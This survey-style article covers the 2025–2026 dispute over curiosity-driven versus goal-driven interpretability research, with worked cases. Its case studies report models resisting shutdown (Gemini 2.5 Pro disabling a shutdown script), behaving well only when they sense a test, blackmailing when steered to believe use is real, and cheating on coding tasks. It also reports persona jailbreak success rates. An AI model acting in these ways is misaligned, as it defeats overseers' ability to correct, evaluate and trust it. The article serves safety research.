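# Curiosity-driven and goal-driven interpretability as research strategies

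## Interpretability research and the dispute over choosing its projects

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, often by studying the computation inside it. This is difficult because nobody decides what any one of the model's billions of numbers is for. Developers write a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers until the model does well on its training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

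Many researchers came to interpretability because of AI safety. They hope that studying a model's internals will reveal deception or hidden aims that its answers do not show, but they disagree about how to choose projects toward that goal. In a curiosity-driven project, the researcher follows whatever looks interesting or puzzling, while a goal-driven project starts from a stated safety problem and the researcher chooses each step to help solve it. The disagreement was already some years old when researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Northeastern University set out their positions in public in the first nine days of December 2025.

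### Basic terms

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them, and produces the next token from the last layer's output. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input text. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number.

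If a language model continues the sentence "She moved to Paris in the spring" sensibly, for example by mentioning the rent or the river, it has encoded that Paris is a city, and its activations at the word "Paris" should carry some trace of this. Researchers call such a trace a feature, meaning a direction in the activations that seems to represent one concept. For example, if each list of activations held only three numbers, the average might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) over many city names and (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) over other words. The difference, (0.8, 0, 0.2), is the direction from the average for other words to the average for city names.

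A probe is a simple classifier that uses such a direction to detect a concept chosen in advance. It multiplies each of a new token's activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. If "Lyon" has the activations (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), it scores 0.70. If "table" has (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), it scores 0.18, and a cut-off between the two scores separates cities from furniture. Real models have thousands of activations per token, and researchers usually train the probe on labelled examples instead of subtracting averages. A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

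Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. If someone adds the city direction at the word "Smith" in "She wrote to Smith", and the model then continues as though Smith were a place, the direction evidently affects the model's behaviour. Steering vectors can take very little work to make. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one that colleagues at Anthropic had used for a model's awareness of being tested. They made it by subtracting the activations on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from those on a prompt like "you're in a test".

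To build the probe or the steering vector, somebody had to think of cities first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second network, which researchers train on a large store of the first model's activations, and its task is to rewrite each list *a* as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength with which that direction appears. Training pushes the sum close to the original list and almost all the strengths to zero. For "Paris", the result might be item 4,207 at high strength, item 911 at lower strength and item 15,032 at very low strength. Training doesn't specify what these items mean. A researcher reads the texts in which item 4,207 is strong, sees that they all contain city names, and labels it "city". Item 911 may turn out to represent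 France, and the third may remain unexplained. The approximation error is the part of the original list that the sum fails to reproduce.

Features are the parts of a network, and a circuit is a set of features that together carry out a behaviour, such as completing "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Completely reverse-engineering a network would mean explaining everything it does in terms of features and circuits.

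Researchers can also learn a good deal about a model without examining its internals. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer ("The user mentions the Louvre, so the city is probably Paris"). Anyone can read this text, though it may omit factors that influenced the answer.

The results of all these methods are hard to check, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore make model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. For example, they might train a model to push every traveller towards Paris and to deny doing so, then ask colleagues who do not know about the flaw to find it.

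### From single neurons to sparse autoencoders

Early interpretability research consisted largely of inspecting networks to see what they contained. Barez and colleagues recount how, in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the layers of an image-recognition network and found that early layers responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, other groups examined the neurons of language networks individually and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though no one had designed them to do so. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues made this kind of inspection into a research programme, "Circuits", which treated a network as a collection of understandable features connected by understandable algorithms.

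Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and most of them came to accept superposition as the explanation. This is the idea that a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and lets unrelated concepts share them. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), written when Olah was at Anthropic, presented the group's work on superposition as the foundation for much larger hopes, including a way to scale the approach up.

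SAEs seemed suited to the task because a dictionary of directions could in principle separate the overlapping concepts. Anthropic reported striking results on a very small model in late 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. At the end of July 2024, Nanda's team released Gemma Scope, an SAE-based tool for examining Google's own models. In an interview for t3n's *So will Google Deepmind KI-Systemen in den „Kopf“ schauen*, the German version of an MIT Technology Review article, he named reverse-engineering the algorithms inside such systems as a main goal of the field. Tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability in these years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's history from September 2026.

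According to the same history, the disappointment came in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and features with precise labels turned out on closer reading to respond to many kinds of loosely related text. On practical tasks, SAEs often did worse than simpler methods. In early 2025, Nanda's team announced that it was giving its SAE research lower priority. By the time Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast that July, Nanda had stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering. He thought a partial view of a model's concepts would still be a real help, provided other safety techniques filled the gaps.

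### The exchange of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team formally announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had given up the aim of complete reverse-engineering for what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team's overall goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, to turn out well. Under the new approach, a project needs a North Star, which is an intermediate safety goal that would bring this closer, and a proxy task, which is something measurable on today's models that serves as evidence of progress. The approach also calls for trying the simplest methods first.

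The team's scheme still included curiosity-driven, exploratory projects alongside focused ones. It asked only that the explorer begin in a promising setting, set a time limit (the team's own target is two weeks) and then look for a task that could confirm the finding. The dispute was over the team's advice to other researchers. The team thought "the marginal interpretability researcher", the next one to choose a project, would probably do more good with safety-relevant tasks on modern models than with ambitious reverse-engineering or undirected basic science.

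Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the comments under the post that reasoning about impact in advance steers people away from important science. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment work, disagreed, and Ngo then clarified that most of his complaint was about other parts of AI safety.

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal that DeepMind had dropped. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he argued that full understanding of how networks compute is still worth pursuing and that the field has made measurable progress towards it. He added in a comment that this was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

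David Bau, who runs a laboratory at Northeastern University, responded to Nanda's post in a talk at an interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers had asked for his view of the post, and he published the talk on 9 December as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He sorted his laboratory's work into three kinds: detecting deception, extending what people can learn from AI, and asking basic scientific questions about what thinking is. He considers the second the most important, but in the talk he defended the third, using the story of Galileo, who turned a telescope on the sky without a practical reason to do so.

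Anthropic's side of the exchange came mainly from Jack Lindsey, whose team of five there had done the work on test awareness that Nanda admired. Lindsey described how he works to the Google DeepMind researchers, who included his description in their announcement. His team takes an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries things until it makes sense. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before that.

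The researchers in this dispute know one another's work well. Nanda, Lindsey and Bau had all co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) eleven months earlier. The DeepMind authors thanked Lindsey and Bau for comments on their draft, and Gao thanked Lindsey and Nanda for comments on his.

### The groups' strategies in 2026

DeepMind's team has largely done what it announced, though it did not drop its older tools. Three weeks after the announcement, it released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of SAEs and related networks for the Gemma 3 models. It then began a series of informal research updates under the name "Language Model Interpretability" team. In one, it reported that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini, Google's main model, seem to come from a single stage of its training. In another, it described simple agents that find differences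 in behaviour between two models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that generates text through many intermediate steps and passes vectors as well words from one step to the next. If nobody can read those vectors, the people monitoring the model will miss much of its reasoning. At least one early member of the field, Conmy, has gone further. On his web page, which gives his employer as Google DeepMind, he wrote in June 2026 that he works on post-training to better align Gemini, and he described his interpretability research in the past tense.

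The evidence about Anthropic concerns its practice more than any declared strategy. The company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published assessment of that model, sets out a range of techniques, which fits Lindsey's account of a team that uses whatever tool is at hand. The glossary in Astral Codex Ten's history traces back to that card through a guide for newcomers. OpenAI is harder to classify because of Gao's disclaimer. Bau's laboratory still calls the internal structure of networks "a grand and fundamental research question", but on the same web page Bau advertises a lie-detection contest with a leaderboard, which is very close to a measurable safety task.

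In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 circuits work who is now at the start-up Goodfire, revived the hope of reading whole networks with an essay titled "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and to foxes. In 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is around 90%.

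These figures changed partly because the method of measurement changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, warned against comparing 1.7% and 90% directly, and Nanda thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Some OpenAI employees spoke of a historic moment, while one observer in the same collection reported that Gao was among the interpretability researchers who found the work merely fine.

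By November 2026, reference works had adopted the vocabulary of the dispute. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in interpretability research, beginning with "pragmatic" and "ambitious". The other four include studying how models change during training and using models to interpret themselves.

### The question in dispute

Nobody in the exchange wants the other kind of work to stop. Google DeepMind's researchers called reverse-engineering one bet among several and agreed that some fraction of the field should do curiosity-driven basic science, but disagreed among themselves about how large that fraction should be. Gao called open-ended exploration immensely valuable and also insisted on good empirical feedback. The two sides disagree about where additional effort should go, at two different scales.

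A researcher with the usual skills who is entering the field, or has just finished a project, can start from a safety problem and a task or from whatever puzzles them most about models. The choice should depend on what other researchers are already doing, which is uncertain. The DeepMind researchers believe that most of the field favours curiosity-driven basic science, but they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

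The dispute also applies to how researchers spend a single month. If a researcher has spent two weeks on a strange pattern in a model's activations and still finds it fascinating, but has no task on which to test it, DeepMind advises extending the project once, for a fixed time, and then dropping it. A team that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users, before it had anything to measure, but it eventually found something.

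Both decisions also depend on the purpose of the research. The DeepMind authors addressed researchers who want AGI to go well and who want results within about ten years. Bau's third kind of research has a different purpose. Someone who mainly wants to know what thinking is could accept everything DeepMind wrote about safety and still continue the same research. The dispute is sharpest between people who all want to make AI safer but expect different projects to achieve it.

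## What makes a project curiosity-driven or goal-driven

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, have each made a steering vector to stop a model from flattering its users, and each vector works in half of the test conversations. Anna wants hers to work in the other half too. She tries another layer, a larger multiplier, and new example prompts, and keeps whatever raises the score. Ben wants to know why his vector works in only some conversations. He reads the conversations where it worked and those where it failed, notices that it fails whenever the user has mentioned a job, and spends the next week finding out how the model represents jobs.

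Anna's project is goal-driven because she chooses her next step by what will help with the flattery problem. Ben's has become curiosity-driven because he chooses his by what puzzles him. The projects need not differ in any other way. Ben may worry about AI risk as much as Anna does. He may also finish with a test, for instance by predicting that his vector will work everywhere once he removes the model's representation of the user's job. He can return to Anna's way of working at any time, so the labels describe stretches of a project better than whole projects or people.

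Some research fits neither label. In the first half of 2024, the Google DeepMind team was improving SAEs and judged new designs largely by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a few dictionary items. The researchers were trying to improve this metric rather than following their curiosity, and the metric did not come from a safety problem. Nanda later said he had not learned much in those months.

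### Three distinctions that cut across this one

Ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete or nearly complete understanding of a network, need not be curiosity-driven. The team behind the 2024 SAE work hoped that SAEs would lead to a readable version of any activation, which is about as ambitious as the field gets, yet it used a metric to guide its decisions. Ambition is also compatible with a safety goal. The Google DeepMind researchers accept that someone could combine their approach with full reverse-engineering, as long as there is a way to show that the findings are true and important.

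Projects also differ in whether they contribute a method, meaning a better way to solve a type of problem, or an understanding of some phenomenon. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by the DeepMind team, were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they stumbled on dictionary items that respond to a name only if the model knows facts about it, and others that respond only if it doesn't. By steering with these items, they could make a model invent facts when it would normally have admitted ignorance, or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. This exploratory work produced a result about how models behave, so it looks like a contribution to understanding. The DeepMind team values it more as evidence that SAEs are good at finding things researchers didn't expect. They also value most safety-relevant interpretability more for what it shows about methods, because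 findings about today's models may not hold for later ones, while a method may carry over.

Goal-driven researchers can look inside a model or study its behaviour from outside. The DeepMind team examined no activations when it investigated whether apparently misaligned behaviour has a harmless explanation. Its test case was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and saw that it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied.

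The DeepMind authors separate the use of internals from the aim of explaining, which gives four combinations:

| | To explain behaviour | For some other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| With the model's internals | Finding the items that respond to known names | Steering a model so that it stops treating a scenario as a test |
| With inputs and outputs only | Reading a chain of thought to see why a model resisted shutdown | Ordinary training and testing |

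The team used to work only on explaining behaviour from internals. It now works on anything that involves internals, explanation, or both.

### Focused and exploratory projects

In Google DeepMind's scheme, a focused project begins with a theory of change, which is an account of how the work could help AGI go well, for example by catching an AI that is scheming against its developers. That aim is too broad to work on directly, so the researchers pick one part of it as their North Star, such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Those systems don't exist yet, so the proxy task is to extract a secret goal from a model organism. The researchers then do whatever helps with that task. They may refine the North Star or replace a proxy task that reflects it poorly, but the theory of change normally doesn't change, because it is why they think the project is worthwhile.

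An exploratory project starts in a promising setting, then follows the researcher's curiosity, and ends with a final check. A setting is promising if it looks useful from several points of view. Examples include models that reason at length and deception by models already in use. The DeepMind researchers leave out toy models, very small language models and purpose-built model organisms, because a researcher can too easily spend months on a quirk that larger models don't share.

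Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did a project of this kind under the team's supervision. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason, so they compared its predictions, token by token, with those of the base model from before that training. The predictions were mostly similar, but they differed greatly at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to recheck its work. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked decently. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at detecting when it should. To check this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They could hardly have planned this experiment at the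 start of the project, because the idea for it depended on their earlier findings.

An exploratory project in DeepMind's sense is therefore a curiosity-driven project that must meet certain conditions. Someone who spends a year on puzzles in a tiny model without ever looking for a task is doing the kind of curiosity-driven research that the team advises against.

The authors often recommend a blend of the two types over pure curiosity, especially to people early in their careers. The researcher chooses a promising setting and a tentative task, explores for a few days, and then keeps the task or changes it. The team did this with transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. One tentative task was to find strange behaviour in the model, and another was to look for signs that it knew it was being tested. Both led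 to findings, including passages in which the model wrote as if frustrated ("My trust in reality is fading"). The team members report that the work was much less productive before they had a North Star in mind. In his talk, however, Nanda used the same transcripts as an example of a setting where a researcher can simply play around and "cool stuff happens". Both accounts may be accurate, since a task that can change every few days does little to restrict what the researcher explores.

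### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind researchers present Anthropic's attempt to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was as well behaved as it looked as a model example of pragmatic work. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, in which the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting files that incriminate it before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them. But more than 80% of the time it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behavior might have been limited to tests.

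The researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features. They found four of these ten by comparing an early version of the model with the finished one and checking which features had become more active on scenarios like these. The labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". The other four of the 14 directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then subtracted a direction at every token and reran the honeypots.

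Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it begin to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most directions the rate was 1–5% or stayed at zero. Suppressing ten random SAE features equally strongly produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough on its own to cause it.

DeepMind summarized the result as a rise in measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%, which is accurate for the most effective direction on this one set of scenarios. The rate rose from zero to a few percent of 50 prompts on a set about sabotaging research, and did not change on a set about financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without steering, and Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the newer model's improvement. Anthropic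 also could not rule out that its directions mixed awareness with something about ethics, but thought this unlikely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct.

Whether this project counts as goal-driven depends on which part of Google DeepMind's post one reads. Early on, the post uses it as the worked example of a focused project, with a theory of change (developers need to evaluate future models), a North Star (stop models from acting differently under test) and a proxy task (suppress the behaviour in a current model). Further down, the post describes how Lindsey's team works and traces the same project to somebody wondering what the model would do if steering convinced it that it was in real use. When steered this way, the model blackmailed people more.

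Even then the team had no score it could safely optimize. It wanted to measure misbehaviour, so searching for the vector that produced the most would have manufactured the result. It could instead try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. But several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests altogether without leading to blackmail, so the researchers could not tell from this success what was going on and had to keep experimenting.

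This looks like curiosity-driven work inside a goal-driven audit, judging by how the researchers chose their next step. Anthropic had to assess the model before releasing it, which determined the subject and made the work urgent, but Lindsey's team still had to decide what to try from day to day. DeepMind's account explains well why the result matters but leaves out how the team got there.

### The Assistant persona

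Christina Lu led a project, under Lindsey's supervision, on the question "What is the Assistant?" It is a purer case of curiosity-driven research because it had no clear goal for its first month or two. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome.

The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and bards. Each model answered 240 questions per character under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. They averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it really played the part to get vectors for the characters. They then found the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors differ most. In all three models, this component ran from fantastical figures at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary Assistant was almost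 at the edge of the professional end, but nearer the middle on the other main components.

The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all the characters, the same subtraction that gives a direction for city names. Models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted away from it when simulated users talked about their emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis:

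*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis (with length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5.

The team tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. These jailbreaks assigned the model a harmful persona, and without the floor they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The floor cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in the two models the researchers tested it on, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They used these same measures to help choose the layers and the height of the floor, so the figure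 may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

The paper by Lu and colleagues reads like a planned investigation. They write that one might suspect the Assistant corresponds to a direction or region in the activations, and that they set out to investigate this hypothesis. But according to Google DeepMind's account, they stumbled on the principal component, and the jailbreak task came later. Papers usually present results in logical order, so anyone who counts each strategy's successes from published work will probably credit too many to planning.

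The DeepMind post also suggests that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had looked for proxy tasks from the start. This is hard to assess. Persona jailbreaks were a known problem with an existing set of test prompts, and subtracting averages is among the first things a goal-driven researcher would try, so such a researcher could have found the axis sooner. But someone working only on jailbreaks seems less likely to have noticed the drift in conversations with distressed users, who aren't attacking the model.

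### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Both curiosity-driven and goal-driven work can look like improvisation. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, also supervised by the DeepMind team, wanted more control over what a model learns from fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller set of examples. Those examples may contain an unwanted pattern that nobody can remove. For instance, if every polite reply in a training set also uses British spelling, nothing in the data indicates whether the model should copy the politeness or the spelling. A more worrying case is a capable model that picks up hints that it is in training.

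They turned this into a severe proxy task in which they had to stop the model from learning an unwanted pattern that was present in every training example, without changing the data. In Google DeepMind's history of the project, which it describes as stylised, the two researchers tried several methods that failed. One removed the unwanted concept from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. They also went through several candidate datasets. The method that finally worked was concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which finds the directions in the activations that correspond to the unwanted concept and removes, or "ablates", them.

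Developers can use CAFT against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions (Lindsey, 2026, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*). CAFT lets them train on such data while blocking some of the concepts through which the fault spreads.

Casademunt and Juang changed their method and data repeatedly, and the DeepMind researchers mention a fair amount of exploration along the way. Casademunt and Juang's project was still goal-driven, because they dropped any idea that did not stop the model from learning the pattern. Ben would have investigated why the idea failed, but they moved on however interesting the reason might have been.

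### Tasks during the work and tasks at the end

Lindsey's team often ends up with a measurable task, as it did with the jailbreaks. But Google DeepMind reports that he is wary of focusing too much on tasks earlier, while his team is still investigating a question with features, probes, steering and any other available method.

Lindsey gave another example in the 2026 podcast. His team studies the more psychological side of language models, including how they represent emotions. It found that the neurons that represent desperation become more active with each failed attempt at a coding task. When the researchers suppress these neurons, the model admits that it cannot do the task, and when they amplify them, it cheats more often. Research on emotions had therefore identified a cause of cheating, a problem that developers want to solve.

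The DeepMind authors do not dispute the results. They regard Lindsey's group as unusually successful at exploration, but give two reasons why others should hesitate to copy it. The group is among the first to see inside each new Anthropic model and has private data such as training transcripts, so it is likely to find something wherever it looks and has less need to abandon a project quickly. It also has very good taste in which leads to pursue. The authors think these advantages justify relaxing their own rules, but they expect many readers to have neither advantage.

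The argument from access fits the Sonnet 4.5 case, which nobody outside Anthropic could have carried out before the model's release. It fits the Assistant project much less well, because Lu and colleagues worked on Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Lindsey remarked that outsiders could do with an open model what his team does with Claude. That leaves taste, which is hard to use as advice because the main sign that researchers have it is that their explorations succeeded.

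### The remaining disagreement

DeepMind's critics object to different things. Gao wants complete understanding, but he also wants good empirical feedback, so his objection has little to do with curiosity. Ngo objects to choosing projects by their expected impact. In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, he asked for more "science-type" work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and less "engineering-type" work. Shah pointed out that engineering in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

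Lindsey is closer to DeepMind than either of them. He works on safety-relevant behaviour in current models and welcomes a task at the end of a project. He and the DeepMind authors disagree about how long to explore before finding one, but since they make an exception for his team, the disagreement is mainly about what everyone else should do. The cases above can't settle it because they all succeeded, and nobody has published a comparable list of explorations that failed. Under DeepMind's time limits, Ben would have to drop his puzzle about jobs within weeks if he found no task for it, but Lindsey's experience suggests that he might need another month.

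## Judging methods by safety tasks and simple baselines

Ben's extra month depends on whether he can find a task for his puzzle. The Google DeepMind team wants the task to be tied to a North Star, and it wants any new method to beat the simplest existing ones on that task. These requirements grew out of the team's 2024 research on SAEs. The team thinks it would have learned much faster from that research if it had tried SAEs on tasks.

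### From a safety goal to a measurable task

Suppose a researcher wants to help catch AI systems that scheme against their developers. Her theory of impact is that developers who can tell when a model is lying will find schemers before they do harm, and her North Star is a method that detects deception in future systems. She can't test such a method yet, so she needs a proxy task on a current model. The DeepMind researchers suggest detecting lies in natural settings, for instance when someone asks a model whether it faked the tests for its code. She must first find such cases and have good reason to think the model was lying rather than mistaken.

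Before starting a task, a researcher should ask whether success would make her believe she was closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, she needs a different task. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a collection of such confessions but miss a model that lies strategically. She should also be able to describe her success without interpretability jargon. "This SAE item is causally meaningful and seems to represent test awareness" is weaker evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more".

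A restriction sometimes makes a task more realistic. People who oversee an AI much cleverer than themselves may not be able to judge its outputs, so researchers can imitate their position by refusing to read a current model's outputs and showing them only to a weaker model. In other cases, no good task exists. The DeepMind team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but in December 2025 it knew too little about what such models would look like to design a good task. The team usually prefers to wait in such cases, though its 2026 study of DiffusionGemma suggests that it did not wait long in this one.

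Once a researcher has a task, she tries the simplest methods first, a policy the team calls method minimalism. She can change the prompt, steer the model, train a probe or read the chain of thought. She can also write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and see how the model continues. If none of these methods works, she finds out why, designs a better method, and compares it with the ones that failed.

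The DeepMind researchers would welcome a very complex method that won such a comparison. But each layer of complexity adds settings to tune and places for bugs, and developers are unlikely to run a complicated method on a model with millions of users. Whether a method counts as simple also depends on what a team already has. Training a large dictionary for a model takes a lot of compute, but if one already exists, looking something up in it is an easy first step.

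### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro disabling a shutdown script ended at the first of these steps. The model ran a command to get each new maths problem, and a message warned that the next call would shut the model down before it had finished the set. Models sometimes disabled the script even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

Methods that use internals take a lot of resources on a model of this size, so the researchers began with the chain of thought. They stopped once they had found the conflict between the instructions there and a clearer prompt had ended the resistance.

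This is good evidence about Gemini in this setting, because an explanation drawn from the chain of thought correctly predicted the effect of changing the prompt. It doesn't extend to every model. Google DeepMind reports that Palisade, a research group that had studied the same behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind researchers could not examine those models, but they speculate that a model specialised for coding may treat a script it can disable as another coding puzzle. The team also got its answer quickly only because Gemini wrote down its dilemma in the chain of thought. Otherwise, they would have needed another source of hypotheses.

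### SAE probes for harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported how SAEs had performed on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe built from a few interpretable SAE features to ignore such patterns and therefore work better on new kinds of prompt.

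The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. The decisive test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. To make the task harder, the researchers turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones. For instance, some training prompts only asked how many words a dangerous request contained, while some test prompts asked the model to repeat one in capitals.

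The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on the new ones. A probe that used a single SAE item could not fit the training data. With about 20 items, the SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

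Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on the new ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered much more on the new prompts.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. In an early version of the data, the researchers noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before the final test, so the linear probe benefited from what they had learned using the SAE. They thought they might have found the flaws without it, but weren't sure.

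### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

Harmful intent might be a bad concept for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Probes had to predict, for example, whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball, or whether one sentence followed logically from another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda were co-authors, so the paper was not an entirely independent check on the DeepMind team's result.

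With so many tasks and so many SAEs, some SAE probe will do best on some task by luck. To account for this, the researchers simulated someone who must choose a method from a toolkit without seeing the test data, a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". The toolkit contained five standard methods, including logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) and a small neural network. For each task, the simulated user picked the method that did best on a validation set and applied it to the test set. The researchers ran this once with SAE probes in the toolkit and once without.

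Adding a new method can worsen such a user's results. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation set and an SAE probe scores 0.92, so the user chooses the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on the test set and logistic regression would have scored 0.90, the user's score is 0.02 lower than it would have been without the extra method. Something like this happened with plentiful, balanced data, where the user picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and average performance fell slightly.

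The researchers had expected SAEs to help mainly under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, and they made one class as rare as 5%. The user now chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks but still gained nothing on average. The researchers also randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and, in eight tasks, changed the kind of text between training and test, for instance by translating it. Because the user could not have relied on validation data in these two conditions, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with flipped labels and often did worse when the text changed.

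The paper also examined uses for which SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting flaws in a dataset, and found that simple methods could do about as well. For example, researchers could find some flaws by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that their early results often misled them. SAEs would look good at first, but the advantage would disappear once the researchers had worked hard to find a strong baseline.

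### AxBench and the reply to it

A probe only detects a concept, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether methods could put a concept into a model's answers. The concepts, 500 for each task, came from the labels of SAE items for two sizes of Gemma 2. This choice ought to have helped the SAEs.

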